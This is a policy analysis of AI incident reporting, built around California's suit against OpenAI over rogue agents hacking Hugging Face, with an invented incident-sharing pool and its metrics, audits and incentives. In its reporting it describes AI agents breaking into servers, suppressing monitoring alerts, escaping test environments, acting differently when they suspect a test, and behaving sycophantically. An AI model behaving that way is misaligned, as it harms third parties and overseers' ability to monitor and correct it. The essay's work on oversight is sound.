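A loss of control need not involve an attack on anyone, so some accounts make the count of 80 incidents sound worse than it is. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, for example, quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued.

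If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed no more than about a third of the losses of control it knew about. Figures on the share of incidents that an AI developer discloses are rare. The share of all incidents disclosed may be even lower, since OpenAI could not count events it had missed. The two counts may also differ for innocent reasons, for example if OpenAI published only the incidents that affected other organisations.

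OpenAI rejects the criticism. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of its subpoenas. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments.

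California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Counting every misleading statement, or everyone who relied on one, could produce a far larger sum. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

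### Does enforcement encourage candour?

A developer that cares only about money will report an incident it could hide when

*q* × *F* > *L*,

where *q* is the chance that a hidden incident comes to light, *F* is the fine for hiding it and *L* is the extra legal cost the developer expects from reporting it. The earlier example of a report that might be used in a lawsuit put *L* at $100,000. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would need to expect at least a 10% chance of discovery. With New York's $3 million for a repeated violation, about 3% would be enough.

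An incident as embarrassing as the one at Hugging Face could have a far higher *L*. If *L* were $2 million, California's fine would be too small to make reporting worthwhile, even if the incident were certain to be discovered. Fines are least effective for near misses, because outsiders rarely discover them unless an auditor can search the logs.

Governments can lower *L* as well as raise *F* or *q*, but the California and New York laws do little to lower it. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but neither California's text nor the New York provisions that IRMI sets out bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. New York directs the office that receives the reports to consider passing them to the attorney general, who can bring a case for penalties. In aviation, by contrast, confidential reports go to NASA rather than to the agency that enforces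 the rules.

The California suit gives developers new reasons to be cautious about what they disclose. On the third page of its complaint, the state cites more than 80 losses of control, a count OpenAI gave to investigators. The state also uses OpenAI's publications, including an October report that the company's agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later paper on how more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that their company should publish less.

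But OpenAI gave the figure of 80, about three times the public count, to the attorney general's office during an investigation, not through voluntary disclosure. The suit also concerns allegedly unsafe tests, misleading assurances and missing information, not simply the fact that OpenAI reported. If the allegations about the subpoenas are true, OpenAI would have avoided at least part of the complaint by answering fully.

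Developers did not immediately stop disclosing incidents. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI's October report and Anthropic's disclosures about the visa forms and the police tip came after that. This is weak evidence that enforcement does not discourage disclosure. An investigation is less frightening than a lawsuit, and Anthropic had other legal reasons to disclose its risks because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. We also cannot see the reports that companies decided not to write.

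The older cases offer better, though indirect, evidence. American hospitals were suspected of altering tests and overruling infection reports after Medicare began tying money to the results, while airline pilots file reports freely under a legal promise. Neither case is enough to predict what AI developers will do, since one lawsuit can cost a developer more than a hospital's annual penalty, and most incidents start with the company's own agents.

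The evidence favours heavy penalties for hiding an incident and limited protection for reporting one. California could protect timely reports in the same narrow way that would suit SAFE, covering the report but not the agent's original logs. Under that rule, OpenAI would have gained nothing by withholding details of its incidents, and the state could still have sued over the break-in.

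## A worked set of metrics and incentives for AI incident and evaluation data

A law that protected timely reports would make AI developers less afraid of writing incidents down, but they would still have to agree on what to count. Suppose that five of them form a pool. A and B are large companies, C, D and E are small ones, and an independent operator receives their data. The pool and its figures are an invented illustration of how the metrics could work together. In the first year, from April 2027 to March 2028, the operator records the following:

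| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours (millions) | 40 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | 120 | 30 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Reports per million agent hours | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Median days from event to discovery | 5 | 35 | 8 | 20 | none |
| Median days from discovery to report | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | none |
| Core fields complete after 30 days | 90% | 95% | 75% | 60% | none |
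| Reports of a failure new to the pool | 24 (20%) | 9 (30%) | 3 (60%) | 1 (50%) | none |
| Shared failures tested for, out of 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixes confirmed, out of fixes promised | 20 of 28 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

The reporting rate alone is an unreliable measure of safety. It ranks E as the safest member and C as the most dangerous, but at the pool's average of about 2.5 reports per million agent hours, a developer with only 200,000 hours has a 60% chance of having nothing to report. E also tested for two failures that others had reported, found one of them in its own system and fixed it. C and D supplied 4 of the 37 new failures, or 11%, from 2.4% of the hours.

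The weakest result is that, on average, 2.5 of the five members tested for each shared failure. They ran 25 of the 50 tests the operator had asked for.

Only the operator should see the whole table. The operator could safely publish the combined rate if it did not also publish the number of reports. With both figures, A could work out the total hours and make a good guess at B's hours.

### One failure or thousands

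In September 2026, *Scoop* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken problematic steps (Mills, 2026). The total included incidents from both tests and real-world use, and counted failed attempts to get round safeguards as well as successful ones. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

Large developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of incidents can be a large count. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. But Mills notes that the model could not complete the task in those tests without escaping. A Russian-language article, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей*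 (2026), adds that Anthropic rated all the cases as low in severity because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

Suppose a developer's software flags 30,000 runs. Its count depends on how many of these rules it applies:

| Counting rule, each added to the ones above | Count |
|---|---|
| Every flagged run | 30,000 |
| Leave out tests built to provoke the behaviour | 6,000 |
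| Leave out attempts that failed | 2,000 |
| Group runs that belong to one event | 150 |
| Group events that have one cause | 12 |

All five counts are correct. A manager could use the first to decide how many people to hire to review logs, and engineers could use the last to see how many things to repair. If each member of a pool chose its own counting rule, the operator would mostly be comparing the members' choices of rule.

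The break-in at Hugging Face raises the same problem of what to count. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, about 700 agents took part in one evaluation and ran code on 41 of the company's server workers. An operator could count 700 agents, 41 workers or one break-in.

The invented pool therefore keeps linked records of runs, events and failures. An event is a connected series of runs, such as one break-in by many agents. A failure is a cause that a single fix would remove. Each of the 157 reports in the first table describes one event. The operator groups the records, so a member cannot lower its count by combining unrelated events.

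An event is reportable if an agent, without being told to, crosses or tries to cross a boundary that somebody was relying on. The operator labels failed attempts as near misses. This rule covers a break-in at a real company during a test. An escape from an environment that testers built for that purpose is not reportable and belongs with the evaluation data.

### Why agent hours are an imperfect denominator

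Incidents per run would be a poor rate because runs differ so much in length. Suppose two developers each have one incident per 100,000 agent hours. If the first developer's runs last six minutes and the second's last ten hours, the first has one incident per million runs, while the second has one per 10,000 runs.

Agent hours remove that hundredfold difference but create smaller ones. A model that works twice as fast finishes the same jobs in half the hours, so its rate per hour doubles even though no more of its jobs go wrong. Ten agents working together for an hour could count as one hour or ten, and the pool counts ten. The pool also collects the number of actions agents take with tools, to help check whether a rate has changed only because the model is faster.

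An hour in which a person approves every command is also much less risky than an hour in which nobody is watching. Separating the two changes the comparison between A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised hours (millions) | 10 | 18 |
| Reports per million supervised hours | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Unattended hours (millions) | 30 | 2 |
| Reports per million unattended hours | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Reports per million hours overall | 3.0 | 1.5 |

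B's overall rate is half of A's, although B has the higher rate in both kinds of work. It looks safer because 90% of its hours are supervised.

Differences in monitoring also distort the rates, since a developer that searches its logs well will find more to report. To correct for this, an auditor runs the same search software on a random quarter of each large member's logs. In logs covering 10 million of A's hours, it finds 38 reportable events, 30 of which A had reported. In logs covering 5 million of B's hours, it finds 25, only 8 of which B had reported. The estimated rates are now 3.8 events per million hours for A and 5.0 for B.

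With so few events, chance could explain that gap. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2.7 to 5.2 for A and from 3.2 to 7.4 for B. The audit removes B's apparent advantage and shows that B reports about a third of what an ordinary search can find, but it does not show that B is more dangerous. Both estimates are still too low if the logs are incomplete or the software misses some events.

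The auditor would need software to do this, because there are too many records to read. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that software can handle the volume, at least when a company searches its own records.

Outsiders have even less information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of AI incidents with an index of usage, and has to discuss the biases of each separately. A change in the ratio between the two could mean that AI has become safer, that people are reporting incidents differently, or that the usage figures are wrong.

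### What a report should contain

A report's completeness score depends on the form used to submit it. *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little agreement on what to ask. OpenAI's form for security flaws had 4 required fields, while CISA's had 18 to 20. The total number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. Only three systems let reporters stay anonymous.

A form with more questions does not necessarily collect more useful information. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. *FLARE-AI* proposes a form with six required fields and 17 to 30 in total, depending on the answers. The form produces a standard, machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers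 and databases at once.

The invented pool borrows this approach. A member answers six questions within four business days and has 30 days to complete the rest, which include the agent's permissions, its level of supervision and who first noticed the problem. The operator scores completeness only after 30 days, so a member has no reason to delay its first report until it knows everything.

The form also has to separate flaws from incidents. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, and an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A working jailbreak is a flaw even if nobody has used it. Without the distinction, a member could submit hundreds of jailbreaks and appear to have had hundreds of incidents.

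The pool measures timeliness by both the delay before discovery and the delay between discovery and reporting. B takes 35 days to discover an incident, but then reports it faster than any other member.

Sometimes someone other than the developer discovers an incident. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* describes failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June 2026. Transluce, an independent research group, reported the attempts to the government on 28 September, 123 and 111 days later, but could not confidently say whose agents they were. The pool therefore accepts reports from outsiders and requires members to keep records that can link an agent to its operator.

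### How members could game the figures

Each metric needs a check that does not rely on the member's own account:

| Metric | How a member could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per million agent hours | Hide events, or leave idle agents running to add hours | Search a random sample of logs; compare hours with computing bills and tool use |
| Time to report | Put off recording the discovery | Compare the stated date with the first alert or internal message about the event |
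| Completeness | Fill the boxes with "unknown" or standard phrases | Ask another member to recreate the failure from the report |
| Share of failures new to the pool | Describe one failure in several ways | Apply one fix; if it stops them all, count one failure |
| Members who tested for a shared failure | Run a test too weak to find anything | First run it on a system known to have the failure |
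| Fixes confirmed | Block only the exact example in the warning | Have an outsider test with unseen variations |

The log search would miss an event if a member deleted its record, but outsiders may still report it. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports identified the most new incidents, but reports from patients, families and risk managers also helped.

Comparing dates takes minutes, but recreating a failure could take an engineer several days. The operator could therefore recreate the failure for one in ten reports, chosen at random after members have submitted them.

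### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Evaluation data needs separate rules because a developer decides which tests to run and can run them again. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They relaxed some of the filters around the models so the tests would work. Anthropic shared its results with OpenAI before publication to reduce misunderstandings, and both companies published their results in August.

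OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes.

A single score would hide the trade-off between refusals and errors. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 of its 30 answers wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 30 of its 90 answers wrong. The second makes three times as many errors, but both get a third of their answers wrong. A pool should therefore record refusals and errors separately.

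Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed too readily with the user.

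Neither company claimed to produce an exact ranking, and both gave good reasons. Anthropic used a text format for tools that suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all transcripts. Its system also did not preserve the models' private reasoning between turns, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a particular disadvantage. OpenAI staff checked the results of one jailbreak test by hand and concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from errors by the automated grader.

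The exercise was more useful for finding behaviour that a company had not thought to test. OpenAI valued Anthropic's unusual scenarios but mostly presented the findings as support for its existing priorities, so it is hard to identify any fix that resulted from the exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected such close cooperation to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing test materials would reach more people.

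In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a more formal arrangement but had not completed it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the resulting data. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* gives the same terms. Both articles draw on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

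The ban on keeping data would reassure each company that its rival could not train on its model's answers. But it would also stop anyone from checking a disputed result later. An independent operator could solve this by holding the transcripts where neither company could use them.

### Leaked tests, unlike conditions and selective results

Publishing test materials helps small developers, but the questions may then end up in companies' training data for new models. A model can learn the expected answers without becoming safer.

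Suppose a model would normally fail 10% of 1,000 test items, but its training data included 400 of them and it now passes all 400. It fails about 60 of the other 600, so its failure rate appears to be 6%. It fails about 100 of 1,000 new items of equal difficulty, or 10%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the operator has good reason to suspect a leak. The operator needs a private set of items for this comparison and must replace them as members use them.

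Differences in test conditions are harder to eliminate. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains in WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a model alone to a complete system and then to several agents. Two members could run the same test and get different results because one allowed a longer conversation or provided better tools.

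The pool asks members to run each test twice, once in a common set-up to make results easier to compare, and once in the set-up the model's developer recommends to show how the model behaves in conditions that suit it. Every result comes with the model's version, tools, safeguards and reasoning settings, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the length of the conversation. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt can miss problems that develop over several turns, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

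Even matched conditions may not resemble ordinary use. In one simulated test that the Russian article describes, Opus 5.5 took potentially harmful actions in about half the runs, but in a third of cases it suspected that it was being tested. The operator can compare a test's results with later incidents to check whether the test predicts them. With five members, firm evidence would take years to gather, but a test that repeatedly missed real failures would soon look doubtful.

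Selective submission can make an unsafe model look safe even if every submitted result is genuine. A model that fails a test half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and its developer could submit only that pass. To prevent this, members register each test and the number of attempts before they begin. They must then submit every result, including those from tests they abandoned.

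The pool's remaining rules concern access and audit:

- All members can see test methods, summary results and the conditions of each test.
- Only named staff can read transcripts that might help someone to build a weapon or attack a computer system, and the operator records each time they do.
- Nobody may train a model on pooled test items or transcripts.
- The operator puts a different invented phrase in each member's copy of the test items. If a model later completes a phrase, the operator knows which copy leaked.
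- An auditor compares registered tests with computing records and rescores a random sample of transcripts by hand.

The operator chooses and pays the auditor. WUSF points out that evaluators whose access and income depend on the company they are testing have a weak bargaining position and a possible conflict of interest.

### Choosing the incentives

The hypothetical pool uses six incentives. None of them rewards members for how many reports they file or penalises them for high incident rates, because a Shapley formula can reward copied or fabricated reports and Medicare's penalties produced no clear safety benefit.

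Under the **safe harbour**, members agree not to use a good-faith report against the company or employee that filed it. Airline pilots report their own mistakes under a similar promise. The safe harbour covers the report but not the original logs, and until legislators act, it offers little protection against the lawsuits that companies fear most.

The operator sends **urgent warnings** to every member and to any other developer at risk. When no such channel existed, four companies had breaches from the same testing problem and disclosed them separately over seven weeks. Members have less reason to contribute if they get warnings anyway, so the pool reserves its other benefits for those that contribute.

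**Fuller access for contributors.** Members can use the detailed archive, the benchmarks and the shared tests if they submit their hours, answer every warning and admit the auditor. E therefore qualifies even though it has no incidents to report. ASIAS similarly asked business aircraft operators for a certain kind of data but set no minimum amount. A might complain that a small rival learns from 120 reports and contributes none. This complaint is stronger here than it was among airlines and business jets, which rarely compete, so the operator should remove customer names and product plans from the archive.

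The auditor draws its own random sample of members' logs, because Medicare's checkers relied on lists from the hospitals and could miss whatever the hospitals had left off. If a member hides ten events and the auditor searches a quarter of that member's logs with software that recognises the hidden events, the auditor has a 94% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 25% if the member hides only one. The pool fines members only for deliberate concealment and offers help to those that missed something by mistake.

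The main objection is that logs contain customers' private data and commercial secrets. The auditor can reduce the risk by running its search on the member's own computers and taking away only the results. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked auditing protocols seventh in importance for AI security and incident sharing second. That ranking deserves some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments.

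**Lower fees and shared staff.** Small medical practices spent more than four times as much per physician on quality reporting as large ones did, so the pool charges by agent hour and employs two people to help small members with reports and tests. If the pool costs $5 million a year to run, A pays about $3.2 million and E about $16,000. Charging by the hour also discourages members from overstating their hours to lower their incident rates, because each extra million hours adds about $81,000 to a member's fee. A and B pay 97% of the fees and may expect to control the pool, so each member has one vote and independent directors hold the majority. Felstead suggests that developers could also share computing power for safety work, which would help C, D and E run expensive tests.

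**Insurance terms.** Nuclear operators have stayed in INPO partly because their insurer requires it. An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to members that pass audits, test for shared failures and confirm their fixes. It should not give discounts for filing few reports, since members could earn them by hiding incidents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, goes further by proposing that insurers build a shared incident database, use test scores when setting prices and require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. Its precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice data to improve practice and, according to the paper, helped to reduce deaths sharply. It also suggests that developers of the most advanced models might need a mutual insurer, like the one nuclear operators own.

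Insurance may be a weaker incentive for AI developers than for nuclear operators. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself advises insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now, and a discount is worth little to buyers if the policy excludes the event that worries them. Past losses are also a poor guide for setting premiums because the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

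The scheme's greatest weakness is its dependence on A and B. If A left, the pool would lose 65% of its hours and the source of 24 of its 37 new failures. A and B might prefer a private agreement like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, with fewer outsiders and no help for small developers. They would probably need an outside reason to stay, such as a large customer that buys only from members or a government that accepts a report to the pool as meeting its reporting rules.

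### Milestones for the first year

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum with its undated pilot, the invented pool publishes its deadlines. It also says what evidence would show that it had met them:

| Date | Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The pool opens | Five named members and published counting rules |
| 30 June 2027 | All members respond to a practice warning | Replies within 24 hours and test transcripts within 14 days |
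| 30 September 2027 | The auditor completes its first search of A's and B's logs | A signed statement of how many hours it searched and any access that a member refused |
| 30 November 2027 | All members complete one shared test | Results for every registered attempt, in both set-ups |
| 31 January 2028 | Outside testers confirm 20 fixes | Results from variations that the members had not seen |
| 31 March 2028 | An average of three members have tested for each shared failure | Test transcripts, including a run on a system known to have the failure |

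If the pool misses a date, the operator must publish the reason within two weeks. The first milestone shows only that the pool exists, but the last two require members to have used the data.

By the end of the invented year, outsiders have confirmed 31 fixes, but on average only 2.5 members have tested for each shared failure, so the pool misses its final target. A and B ran 16 of the 20 tests the operator asked them to run, while C, D and E ran 9 of 30. The operator should therefore spend more of the second year's budget on shared staff and computing time for the small members.
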